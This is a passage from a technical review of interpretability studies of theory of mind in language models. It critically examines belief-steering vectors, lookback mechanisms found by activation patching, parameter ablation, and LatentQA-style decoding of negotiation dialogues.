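The belief vector did at least as well as inference-time intervention in every case, and far better in Llama-2-13B-chat. But the comparison may understate how well inference-time intervention can work. Zhu and colleagues had good results only with the joint direction, which came from a four-way probe, whereas Bortoletto and colleagues describe only two-way probes. If they steered with the protagonist direction, weak results were to be expected.

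### Models that may always pick the same letter

Without steering, Llama-2-7B, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B all scored 44% on each of the three kinds of question in the true-belief condition, in the false-belief condition and for both versions together.

These scores mean that each model got both versions right for 44% of the stories and both wrong for 56%. Since the right answer reverses between the versions, each model must have named a different milk in each version of every story. Always choosing option a would cause this if the right answer had the same letter in both versions and that letter was a in 44% of the stories. A belief about Noor, or even a bias towards oat milk, seems unlikely to cause it. The appendix doesn't explain how the options were ordered, so the option-a explanation is an inference from the scores.

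If this is what happened, always choosing option b would give 56%. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 56%, 56% and 55% on both kinds of belief question without steering, so it may have chosen b almost every time. With inference-time intervention, Pythia-70M, Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B scored 54% in all nine cells. Bortoletto and colleagues count these as improvements, but the models may only have switched from one letter to the other.

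The discrimination score doesn't detect this. Always choosing a would give 0.44 + 0.44 − 1 = −0.12 and always choosing b would give 0.12, although neither strategy depends on what Noor saw.

With the belief vector, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-7B-chat and all six Pythia models got both versions right for 48% to 61% of the stories. That is close to the 56% they could get by always choosing b, so their gains are poor evidence of better reasoning about beliefs. The same applies to Llama-2-13B and both larger chat models on action questions, where they scored 55%, 54% and 60%. Only Llama-2-70B, with 73%, clearly exceeded 56% on action questions.

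### A separate setting for each cell

The appendix lists the layer and steering strength used for each accuracy score, and these differ between table cells. For example, Llama-2-7B's forward-belief scores come from three different settings.

| Measure | Accuracy | Layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-belief condition | 66% | 11 | 2.0 |
| False-belief condition | 71% | 31 | 1.0 |
| Both versions right | 54% | 0 | 2.0 |

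A researcher who chooses a separate setting for each condition can report gains in both even if no single setting improves both. For example, one setting might make the model treat every character as informed, and another might make it treat every character as mistaken. For the same reason, combining the 66% and 71% into a discrimination score would be meaningless.

Each of the 12 models has three such sets of scores, one for each kind of question. Only one of the 36 sets, Llama-2-13B-chat's on forward-belief questions, uses the same setting for all three measures.

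In two cells of the table, the steering strength is zero, so the "steered" model is the unsteered one. If the researchers always took the best setting and allowed zero, the table could never show that steering did harm. They used Zhu and colleagues' split of training and test stories, but they don't state whether they chose the settings on the training or the test stories.

Choosing the layer and steering strength on the test stories could have inflated the results, and the size of this effect can be estimated. The table lists strengths of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and Llama-2-13B-chat has 40 layers, which allows 120 settings. If steering had no effect and the model had about an even chance of getting each of 100 stories right, the best of 120 independent results would still be about 13 points above the average. Many of the smaller gains in the table could therefore be luck, but gains of 44 and 56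 points could not.

The asterisks for statistical significance don't help to separate them. The table marks Llama-2-70B's rise from 93% to 94% on action questions as significant but not Llama-2-13B-chat's rise from 72% to 97% on backward-belief questions, which can't be right with 100 stories.

Bortoletto and colleagues also tested the vectors on stories with an event that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. They report that steering improved accuracy in every model. However, the 24 accuracies and 12 settings in the table of these results are identical to those for the true-belief condition of the forward-belief questions. Two different sets of stories would not produce the same figures for all 12 models, so one table probably contains the wrong numbers. The test therefore can't show whether steering leaves other answers intact. The researchers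 report no test with random vectors.

### What the vector brought out in Llama-2-13B-chat

These objections weaken the forward-belief result for Llama-2-13B-chat the least. With a single setting, the model's accuracy rose from 84% to 97% in the true-belief condition and from 56% to 94% in the false-belief condition. Its discrimination score rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

On backward-belief questions, the 94% accuracy in the false-belief condition and the 87% for answering both versions correctly come from the same steering setting. True-belief accuracy must therefore lie between 87% and 93%, which puts the discrimination score between 0.81 and 0.87, compared with 0.20 without steering.

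A weaker bias towards the real state of the world could account for most of steering's effect in Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-2-13B-chat. On the same bell-curve assumptions, removing that bias completely would have given Llama-2-13B-chat a score of about 72% in each condition on forward-belief questions. Either steering also helped the model tell the two versions apart, or it removed another obstacle, such as a preference for one letter. The individual answers would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include them.

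The vector is the same for every story, so it can't contain information about what Noor saw. This is a good reason to call the result elicitation. But the researchers added the vector at layer 12 of 40, so steering may have changed how the later layers work out the belief as well as whether the model reports it.

The vector transfers unevenly to other questions. Backward-belief questions offer exactly the same two options as forward-belief questions (Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, or almond milk). Action questions offer different options, and there the share of stories that Llama-2-13B-chat got right in both versions rose only from 38% to 54%. The vector may therefore be tied to sentences about what someone believes. If it strengthened a representation of Noor's belief that the model also uses to predict her actions, it should have helped more on action questions.

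The steered model's backward-belief scores are also surprisingly high, since it agreed with the answer key more often than people did. It may have followed the pattern behind the stories more rigidly than a person would.

### Emotion probes in Gemma-3-4B

In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Ivan Chulo and Ananya Joshi used the same method to find out what steering changes inside a model. They built belief vectors for Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-4B from 752 BigToM examples, half true-belief and half false-belief. They then tested the model on 1,000 forward-belief stories, all in the false-belief condition.

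Steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The model corrected 217 of its wrong answers, but the net gain was only 142, so it must also have changed 75 right answers to wrong ones. A vector that just made the model's choices more erratic would also move accuracy towards 50%. Without a true-belief condition or a random vector for comparison, we cannot tell whether steering made the answers depend more on what the character saw.

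Chulo and Joshi also trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning an assumption or identifying an emotion. For each action, Gemma wrote 700 short first-person examples about everyday life. The researchers then counted the layers, from 10 to 20, in which each probe detected its action, with and without steering.

With steering, the probe for perceiving emotions detected its action in 1.73 more layers on average, the probe for generating hypotheses in 1.63 more, and the probe for questioning in 1.24 fewer. The paper's abstract instead gives 2.23 more for perceiving emotions and 0.78 fewer for questioning, without explaining the difference. The reported increases averaged over all 15 emotional actions are only 0.35 and 0.22 of a layer. For the creative actions, which include generating hypotheses, the increases are 0.24 to 0.35 of a layer.

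Chulo and Joshi conclude that steering improves the answers through emotional processing, but they did not run two experiments that could test this. If they are right, keeping the belief vector but removing its effect on the emotion directions should eliminate most of the gain. Strengthening the emotion directions without the belief vector should also improve the answers.

The probe readings could also have changed without any change in how the model processes emotions. Adding α**v** to an activation adds α**w** · **v** to a linear probe's reading, where **w** is the probe's weight vector. If the belief vector points partly in the same direction as the emotion probe, the reading rises for every text, including text with no emotional content. This could have happened because Chulo and Joshi built belief vectors for layers 14 to 30 and read the probes in layers 10 to 20, so the two ranges overlap.

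They also averaged the changes over all 1,000 stories, although steering didn't change whether the model answered correctly on 708 of them. If emotional processing produced the better answers, the emotion readings should have risen most in the 217 stories where steering corrected a wrong answer and least in the 75 where it made a correct answer wrong. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

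## How a model links a character to what the character saw

Probes and steering vectors can show that a model's activations contain information about Noor's belief, but not how the model works out that belief. To do so, the model has to connect distant parts of the text that describe the character, the object in the question and what the character saw happen to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced these connections with activation patching, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

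### Bob, Carla and their drinks

Patching works best with pairs of stories that differ in one detail, but BigToM's stories are hard to edit that way. If opening a gate releases a flood, a version in which the gate stays closed no longer makes sense. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote a set of simpler stories, CausalToM. In one of them, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Carla believes the cup contains coffee. Bob has no belief about the cup, and the prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" in such cases. Some versions add that one character can see what the other does. If Bob can see Carla, he should believe that the cup contains coffee.

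The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | Visibility not mentioned | Visibility stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2 | 31.0 |

Only the top three models exceeded 80% in both conditions, so Prakash and colleagues examined the internals of those three. Each patching experiment used 80 stories that the model answered correctly.

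Nobody in these stories has a false belief. Bob either knows what a container holds or knows nothing about it, so a model can answer the question about Carla's belief by recalling what Carla poured into the cup. The main experiments therefore show how a model keeps track of who did and saw what. Attributing false beliefs requires this tracking but may also require more.

### Following the coffee through the layers

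Prakash and colleagues propose that the model tags each item with its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. The tag doesn't depend on the word itself, so Carla would get the tag "first character" if the story began with her.

The table shows how Llama-3-70B processes the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The layers listed are those where patching had the effect the proposal predicts.

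| Step | Position in the text | What happens | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Carla" and "cup" in the story | The names hold the tags "second character" and "second object" | 20–34 |
| 2 | "coffee" in the story | Copies of both tags sit beside coffee's own tag, "second drink" | 33–38 |
| 3 | Last token of the prompt | The same two tags arrive from the question | by 34 |
| 4 | Last token | The tags match those at "coffee", and the model copies "second drink" from there | 34–52 |
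| 5 | Last token | The model finds the drink with that tag and copies the word "coffee" | 52–56 |

Steps 4 and 5 are both what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model keeps two copies of a tag: an address beside information that may be useful later, and a pointer at the later token where the model uses it. An attention head matches the two copies and brings the information to the later token. Because the model reads the story before the question, it makes sense for it to label the story's contents rather than work out every possible answer in advance.

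The matching uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention:

share of attention on token *s* ∝ exp(**q** · **k**ₛ / √*d*)

The head computes the vector **q** from the pointer at the last token and the vector **k**ₛ from the address at token *s*. Both vectors have *d* entries.

In an invented example, let +1 mean "first" and −1 mean "second", and ignore √*d*. The question about Carla and the cup gives the pointer (−1, −1). Its dot product with coffee's address, (−1, −1), is 2, and its dot product with beer's address, (1, 1), is −2. If the head attends only to these two tokens, about 98% of its attention goes to "coffee". A question about Bob and the cup gives the pointer (1, −1), whose dot product with each address is 0. Neither drink matches, so the right answer is "unknown". The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues wrote out has no step for this case, so it remains unclear how the model produces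 that answer.

### Patching in the wrong drink

One experiment tests a prediction that would be unlikely to hold by chance. In the original run, the model answers that Carla believes the cup contains coffee. In another run, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the tea run into the coffee run.

If that activation already contains the word, the model should answer "tea". But if it contains only the tag "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which isn't the right answer in either run. Patching any layer after 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, while patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently made it answer "beer". A model that had merely memorised which answers go with which stories would not be expected to answer "beer".

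Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the patched model gives the predicted answer. It was 100% for the word itself. For the other steps, the paper plots accuracy by layer but does not give exact figures.

To test step 2, they reversed the order of the story's two sentences and copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from that version into the original. The words stay the same, so only information about order should change. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model now answered "beer", most reliably when they copied activations in layers 33 to 38.

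For step 1, they swapped the tags on the names and containers. The answer changed only when they kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new tags reached both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. This is a useful control, because a patch that only disrupted the model would have changed the answer in both cases.

They also patched only a small part of the activation, which an algorithm had selected. Replacing the whole activation gave the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on the algorithm's selection.

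### When Bob can see Carla

Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. If the model is then asked what Bob believes the cup contains, it should answer "coffee" instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives the sentence about visibility its own tag, which later tokens use to fetch information about Carla.

They took a run in which Bob can't see Carla and patched in activations from one in which he can.

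| Position of the patch | Layers in which it gives Bob knowledge of the drink |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens | after 31 |
| Both | all layers after 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing either position alone is not enough. Prakash and colleagues think the lookup takes place in these layers, because replacing one position leaves a pointer that doesn't match its address. But any transfer that takes several layers could produce the same result, since only part of the information has moved partway through. The experiment is stronger evidence for when the information moves than for a matching tag being what moves it.

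They suspect that the model fetches Carla's character tag. In the example with +1 and −1, replacing Bob's tag with Carla's would turn the pointer (1, −1) into (−1, −1), which matches coffee. This is speculative, because a story with only two people can't show whether the tag means "Carla" or "the other person".

Stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks would help to settle this. All three models could solve them when the story didn't mention visibility, and patching experiments on Qwen2.5-14B found the same two lookbacks. None solved them reliably when the story stated who could see whom, so the researchers had no reliable behaviour to trace. Retrieval by order may also become less dependable as a story grows. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies how it fails when a text contains more groups of linked items, and proposes that models also use other methods, such as looking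 for the group that contains the word in the question.

### The same steps in Noor's story

BigToM allowed only some of these experiments, but it includes false beliefs. In one test, the correct answer about Noor's belief was "almond milk", the second state the story gives for a pitcher. Prakash and colleagues patched in the last token's activation from an unrelated story whose correct answer, "thrilling plot", was the first state in that story. In layers 33 to 51, the patch made Llama-3-70B answer "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. After layer 59, it made the model answer "thrilling plot".

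Prakash and colleagues also swapped activations between true-belief and false-belief stories, and the model switched to the other state. The patch worked up to layer 17 when applied at the sentence about what the character noticed, and after layer 26 when applied at the question. This is the best evidence that Llama uses a similar mechanism when beliefs and reality differ, although they call it preliminary.

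The tags occupied different parts of the activation in BigToM and CausalToM, so a steering vector built from one set of stories could fail on another even if the model solves both the same way.

Order of mention may also explain some of steering's effect on Mistral. BigToM's stories normally mention the original state before the new one, so a vector that seems to steer the model towards the original state may only steer it towards the state mentioned first. A story that mentioned the new state (almond milk) before the original one (oat milk) would distinguish the two explanations.

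### Beliefs and photographs

Researchers had already found similar ordering tags when models keep track of ordinary facts, such as which object belongs to whom, so the tags are not specific to reasoning about minds. The way a model keeps an outdated belief separate from the present situation might be.

Psychologists control for this with false-photograph stories. In one, someone photographs a cup on a shelf, somebody else moves the cup to a table, and the reader is asked where the cup is in the photograph. As with a false belief, the answer is an earlier state of the world, and knowing where the cup is now can interfere, but the question is about a photograph rather than a mind. If a person or a brain region responds differently to false-belief and false-photograph stories, the difference is therefore less likely to come from general demands such as memory, language or following a change.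 *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (2025) applies the same contrast to 11 language models, with ten stories of each kind.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, used the photograph control on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the three models that Prakash and colleagues examined. The prompts separately varied what the character believed, what was true and which answer was correct, because a head that responds to a mismatch between belief and reality could otherwise be confused with one that prepares a particular answer. Sahin tested which heads influence the answer and compared how similar the model's activations were across prompts.

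A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation still matched the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer both when the representation was a belief and when it was a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer, which resembles the last step in Prakash and colleagues' account. Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting mismatches, rather than having circuitry specialised for minds or merely remembering familiar stories.

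The same heads can matter in both kinds of story and still matter more in one, so the conclusion depends on how similar in size the effects are. Both kinds also describe a state that then changes, followed by a question about the earlier state. The heads might therefore distinguish "before" from "after" without representing that anything is a belief or a picture. Asking where the cup was before somebody moved it would test this, because that question involves neither a belief nor a picture.

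Steele and colleagues reached a similar view from their stories about coloured cups. They argue that a model puts the colour it is about to name in the same small part of the activation whether the question concerns reality or somebody's belief, and that a separate "router" determines which colour goes there. They also report that the model uses the same part for beliefs about other people's beliefs. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the argument from belief to other mental spaces, the linguists' term for the separate situations that phrases such as "Anna believes" or "in the film" introduce. It argues that one router serves many of them.

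A model can have theory of mind even if it relies on a general mechanism, since an ability doesn't need parts reserved for it. But a steering vector built from belief stories may then act on outdated information of any kind, not only on beliefs. None of the steering experiments described so far included photograph questions, which would have shown whether their gains were specific to reasoning about minds.

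### Damaging a few parameters

Damage offers another way to find out what an ability depends on. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters whose change would most affect performance on theory-of-mind stories. They estimated this from how steeply the loss changes with each parameter θᵢ:

sensitivity of parameter *i* ≈ average over stories of (∂loss / ∂θᵢ)²

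The researchers left out parameters that were also important for predicting ordinary text, then replaced each remaining one with the average of the other parameters in its matrix. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, lowered its scores. Changing parameters at random had no such effect.

The tests were Kosinski's versions of the Sally-Anne story and the story of Sam's mislabelled bag, each with three controls in which the character is not mistaken. The table's false-belief column gives accuracy when Sam trusts the label, and its informed column when she learns what is really in the bag. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

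| Model | Average of all eight versions | Sam, false belief | Sam, informed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 94.5 → 81.5 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.8 → 51.7 | 87.5 → 96.0 | 89.5 → 66.5 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3 → 38.1 | 18.5 → 54.5 | 77.0 → 40.0 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 74.0 → 73.0 | 93.0 → 90.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

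As expected, Llama-3-8B's discrimination score on Sam's story fell, from 0.61 to 0.14 with the informed version as the true-belief condition. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is stranger, because its average hardly changed while its false-belief accuracy tripled and its accuracy on the informed version almost halved. Its discrimination score stayed at about −0.05, so the damage seems to have shifted its answers from the real contents towards the label without changing how well it distinguished the two versions.

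Wu and colleagues tried a range of proportions of parameters for each model and reported the one that did the most damage. This makes the declines look larger than they would with a proportion fixed in advance.

They link the effect to rotary position embedding, which most of these models use to encode word order. This method rotates pairs of numbers in the vectors **q** and **k** by an angle that grows with the token's position, so how well two tokens match depends partly on the distance between them. The sensitive parameters mostly affected the pairs with the largest values. Many heads also direct spare attention to the first token of a text, and the damage disrupted this pattern. At the positions where this happened, the average angle between **q** and the first token's **k** grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees. Together with a slight shortening of both vectors, this lowered their product by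 about a fifth, and the freed attention went to the wrong words.

When Stevens Institute of Technology announced the work's publication in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, Zhang, one of the researchers, said that models use built-in patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The experiments support the weaker claim that these patterns help models pass false-belief tests. The damaged models also got worse at copying text, especially longer passages, and most scored lower on MMLU, the exam in school and university subjects. The damage may therefore have lowered false-belief scores by impairing general skills that the tests require, rather than theory of mind itself.

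Jamba, the one model without rotary embeddings, was unharmed, as the explanation predicts. But Jamba's architecture is also largely different in other ways, so this result could have another cause.

Damaging selected parameters can show that a model needs them to do a task under the test conditions. To show that they serve theory of mind in particular, researchers would also have to find that the damage spares tasks of similar difficulty, such as false-photograph stories. The evidence would be stronger still if damage elsewhere harmed those tasks but spared theory of mind. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) use a more careful design, switching off units selected with theory-of-mind tasks and comparing the effect with that of switching off control units. They ask whether models also use the selected units to understand what speakers imply. If so, switching them off should harm both abilities.

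Wu and colleagues' result is compatible with the lookback account, since a model that can't track positions would probably have trouble tagging characters and drinks by order. But their experiments don't test this, and the same damage would affect almost anything else that depends on word order.

### Finding the step that failed

A probe may show that a model holds the right belief while giving the wrong answer, but it can't show what went wrong in between. Knowing the mechanism helps narrow down the error. Suppose Llama wrongly answers that Carla believes the cup contains beer. If the last token holds the tag "first drink" in layers 34 to 52, the model has matched Carla to the wrong drink and has no correct answer at that position to express. If the last token holds "second drink" instead, the error occurs later. Only the second case is strictly an expression gap, because the model has selected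 the right belief but does not output it.

Patching can tell these cases apart. Researchers would take a matched run in which the second drink is again the right answer and the model gives it, then copy the last-token activation at layer 40 from that run into the failed one. If the model now answers "coffee", its later layers work and the mistake arose earlier. If it still answers "beer", the mistake arises in the later layers.

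Prakash and colleagues didn't run this test because they studied only correct answers. In their results, the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 94.8% to 71.9% when the stories stated who could see whom. This suggests the model had trouble using visibility rather than linking people to drinks, but those stories are also longer, which could explain some of the drop.

Two papers trace failures in simpler tasks, where a model has to remember which items in a prompt belong together. *Legible Failures* (2026) calls a failure legible if a linear probe can still recover the right item when the model names the wrong one. Across 14 models, probes on failed answers beat a baseline by an average of 20 percentage points. An intervention raised accuracy by an average of 17 points in the eight models it was tested on. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) patched activations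 from successful runs into failed ones. In three model families, late attention layers restored the right link and late feed-forward parts corrupted it. The paper also reports that performance recovered dramatically when the links were restated every 128 tokens, so the models could use the information when it was nearby.

If the same holds for beliefs, some models may retrieve what Noor believes and then override it in their last layers. But neither paper tested beliefs, and a belief the model has to infer is harder to recover than a link stated in the prompt.

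The closest work on theory of mind is *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which examines wrong answers about beliefs several levels deep in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. The models often answered a shorter version of the question. For example, a model asked where Ann thinks Ben thinks Cal thinks the key is might instead answer where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is. On questions with four levels, this mistake accounted for 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's.

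To find out which evidence the models had used, the researchers stopped them from attending to one paragraph at a time. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that supported the full question lowered the log-probability of the answer by 12 to 17 nats, making the answer at least 160,000 times less likely. When the model had answered a shorter question instead, hiding that paragraph had little effect. The paragraph that supported the shorter question mattered most in 81% of these cases for one model and 90% for the other.

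These models had therefore selected evidence from the wrong perspective. On the lookback account, this looks more like a failure to match the right people to the right event than a failure to report a match already made. For these errors at least, that is evidence against an expression gap in the strict sense. Accuracy on questions designed to resist shortcuts rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen when the models only had to record who knew what and a separate program followed the chain of perspectives. The models could extract much of the information, but the program did the step they had failed at.

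As of October 2026, no published work appears to trace errors on simple false-belief stories, such as Mistral's answer about Ravi's mangoes, to a particular step. The obstacle is partly practical. Prakash and colleagues could map the mechanism because their three models almost always succeeded. The steering experiments used models that often fail, and nobody has yet shown that those models follow the same steps.

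## Negotiation and persuasion dialogues

Most of the experiments described so far ask a model directly about a character's beliefs or actions. In a conversation, a model has to take the other person's beliefs and wishes into account without being asked about them. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) illustrates a failure to do this in a negotiation over camping supplies. The model correctly answers "firewood" when asked what its partner wants, but offers water when told only to continue the negotiation. It makes a suitable offer once the prompt tells it to consider the partner's mental states.

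This resembles the gap in SimpleToM, where models described Mary as unaware of the mould but often predicted that she would report it. Li, Shi and Deng claim that they can close the gap by changing the model's activations so that its replies reflect what it has already inferred. They tested this on two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### The campsite and the botanical garden

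The negotiations come from *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which uses 395 conversations between people playing neighbours at a campsite. Each pair divides three packages each of food, water and firewood. The dataset labels three things as a conversation goes on:

- desire, meaning how a participant ranks the three items, as far as she has revealed it
- belief, meaning how she thinks her partner ranks them
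- intention, meaning what she is trying to do with an utterance, such as build rapport or describe a need

An answer about desire or belief counts as correct only if all three ranks are right. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 63% of desires and 58% of beliefs right, while people got 91% of each.

These beliefs are simpler than Noor's because both participants see every message, so neither misses an event as Noor does. In the sample dialogue that Chan and colleagues print, each participant's belief always matches the ranking the partner has revealed. If the rest of the dataset is similar, a model can answer belief questions just by reporting the partner's desires. The dataset has no false-belief condition, so there is no discrimination score.

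*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 525 dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to do something. In one, Bob wants Alice to come on a tour of a botanical garden, but she would rather go shopping. Alice's desires shift as Bob talks to her, while his stay the same. Multiple-choice questions ask about both people's desires, beliefs and intentions.

### One copy reads, another answers

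CoSToM uses two copies of the same model.

1. The first copy, the encoder, reads the dialogue. The researchers take its activations from one layer.
2. They insert these activations into the second copy, the decoder. The decoder also receives a question, such as how each person ranks the items, but not the text of the dialogue.
3. They compare the decoder's answer with the correct label.
4. They train the encoder to reduce the error and leave the decoder unchanged.
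5. To produce a reply, they give the decoder an instruction to continue the conversation instead of a question. The trained encoder still reads the dialogue, and the unchanged decoder writes the reply.

The error in step 3 is the usual loss for a language model:

loss = −log *P*(correct answer | question, encoder's activations at layer *l*)

Although the decoder stays fixed, the researchers can calculate how a small change in the activations would affect its answer, and therefore how to change the encoder. Only the layers up to *l* affect the activations at *l*, so only those layers need training.

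Li, Shi and Deng don't change the encoder's original parameters either. They add small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters (for low-rank adaptation), to its layers:

new output = **Wx** + 2**BAx**

Here **W** is one of the layer's original matrices and **x** is its input. The adapter **A** reduces **x** to 16 numbers, and **B** expands them to the size of the output. The factor of 2 is a setting the researchers chose.

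They call this activation steering, but it differs from adding a fixed vector. A steering vector for Llama-3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which are added to the activations unchanged whatever the text. The adapters have about 1.3 million parameters per layer, and what they add depends on **x**, so they can add one thing when the partner asks for firewood and another when the partner asks for water.

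### "Causal tracing" and LatentQA

Li, Shi and Deng chose which layers to train by first running steps 1 to 3 with an untrained encoder and measuring how often the decoder answered correctly. They call this causal tracing, though the term usually refers to a different method, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where GPT models store facts. Meng's team gave a model a sentence about the Space Needle and added noise to the words that name it, so the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

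That procedure tests what causes a model's own answer. Li, Shi and Deng instead test whether a second model can extract an answer from the first one's activations. Their method is a kind of probe that uses a language model in place of a linear classifier, so it can't show whether the first model uses the information.

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the idea of asking questions about activations in ordinary language with LatentQA in 2024. *Activation Oracles* (2025) separates the task of answering open-ended questions about activations from the method Pan and colleagues used to train a model for it. Their method trains a decoder on examples that each contain activations, a question about them and the correct answer, which the decoder learns to give. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this training as a remedy for a weakness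 of earlier methods, whose decoders had to interpret activations unlike anything they had been trained on. Like those earlier methods, CoSToM does not train its decoder, and it trains the encoder instead.

In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) had already applied LatentQA to the campsite conversations. They tried to read each participant's ranking of the three items from Llama-3 models, using either a trained decoder or a linear probe. The table shows the percentage of rankings they read correctly from the 8-billion-parameter model in 100 test dialogues, with separate figures for the first and second participants.

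| Layer | Linear probe | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 / 21 | 63 / 55 |
| 15 | 10 / 23 | 62 / 70 |
| 25 | 18 / 28 | 43 / 28 |

Three items can be ranked in six ways, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The linear probes barely beat that. Jafari and colleagues conclude that a single activation doesn't hold enough information to reconstruct what the speakers want. The probes received only the last token's activation, while the decoder received activations from every token.

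But a decoder that receives information about every word may be able to reconstruct the conversation and work out the rankings itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, for some tasks, the descriptions such methods produce add nothing to what the decoder could get from the input text.

### Information in the first few layers

The same objection applies to CoSToM's results before training. The table shows how often the decoder answered correctly about the first participant in 711 negotiation examples, using activations from different layers of Llama-3-8B. The paper doesn't define the first row, "Base", which presumably gives the model's accuracy when it reads the dialogue and answers directly.

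| Source of the answer | Intention | Desire | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 18.00 | 39.80 | 19.55 |
| Layer 0 | 12.66 | 37.41 | 24.05 |
| Layer 2 | 13.92 | 40.79 | 25.04 |
| Layer 6 | 9.28 | 38.96 | 23.21 |
| Layer 10 | 5.77 | 22.36 | 11.53 |
| Layer 24 | 4.78 | 2.39 | 8.86 |

Li, Shi and Deng conclude that models encode theory of mind mainly in their early layers and that the information fades in later ones. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2, by contrast, probes for a character's belief worked best in the middle layers or improved only there.

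A simpler explanation of the early-layer result is that those activations still closely resemble the words of the dialogue. The decoder has the same layers as the encoder, so it can process them much as if it had read the text. This explanation is an inference from the table. Giving the decoder the word vectors from before the first layer would test it, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

The table also shows little sign of hidden knowledge. For the first participant's desire, the best layer gives 290 correct answers out of 711, and the direct method gives 283. For the second participant's desire, the direct method is more accurate, at 44.59% against 37.41% for the best layer.

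A few of the other results favour decoding. Qwen2.5-7B's direct answers identified the second participant's intentions in 8.58% of cases, while decoding its layer 0 activations did so in 21.10%. But the advantage is largest at this first layer, before the encoder has processed the text much, so it probably comes from how the method presents the dialogue and the question. In the persuasion dialogues, decoding raised Llama's accuracy on the persuader's desire from 37.88% to 52.84%, but that question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

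The information may still be present at layer 24 despite the low accuracy, because an untrained decoder may be unable to read activations from so late a layer, especially if they go into one of its own early layers. Li, Shi and Deng's code has separate settings for the layer it reads from and the layer it writes to. Jafari and colleagues' trained decoder still read 43% and 28% of the rankings from layer 25 of a similar model, although with a different set of questions.

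Li, Shi and Deng also report that Llama represents the persuader's belief best at layer 2, desire at layer 4 and intention at layer 6, and compare this order to human cognitive development. The differences between layers are too small to support that comparison. Accuracy on desire, for example, is 51.03% at layer 2, 52.84% at layer 4 and 52.06% at layer 6, a range of seven answers out of 388.

### What training changed

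After training, the decoder could read most mental states from every layer. In the negotiations, its accuracy on the first participant's desire at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B rose from 2.39% to 51.48%. Li, Shi and Deng describe this as rescuing a collapsed signal. But training rewards the encoder for producing activations that the decoder can read, so much of the rise may come from the encoder learning a format that suits the decoder.

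The direct answers are a better baseline, and the gain over their 39.80% is about 12 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning can achieve a similar result. When Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on NegotiationToM, the model got 50.2% of desires right, although they may have divided and scored the data differently.

In the persuasion dialogues, Llama's accuracy on the persuader's desire at layer 2 rose from 51.03% to 99.23%. Because persuaders always want the other person to agree, an encoder could achieve this by learning to signal the same answer every time. Qwen2.5-7B already answered 98.45% of these questions correctly without training, so Llama's low initial score may reflect trouble with the question itself rather than with inferring what the persuader wants.

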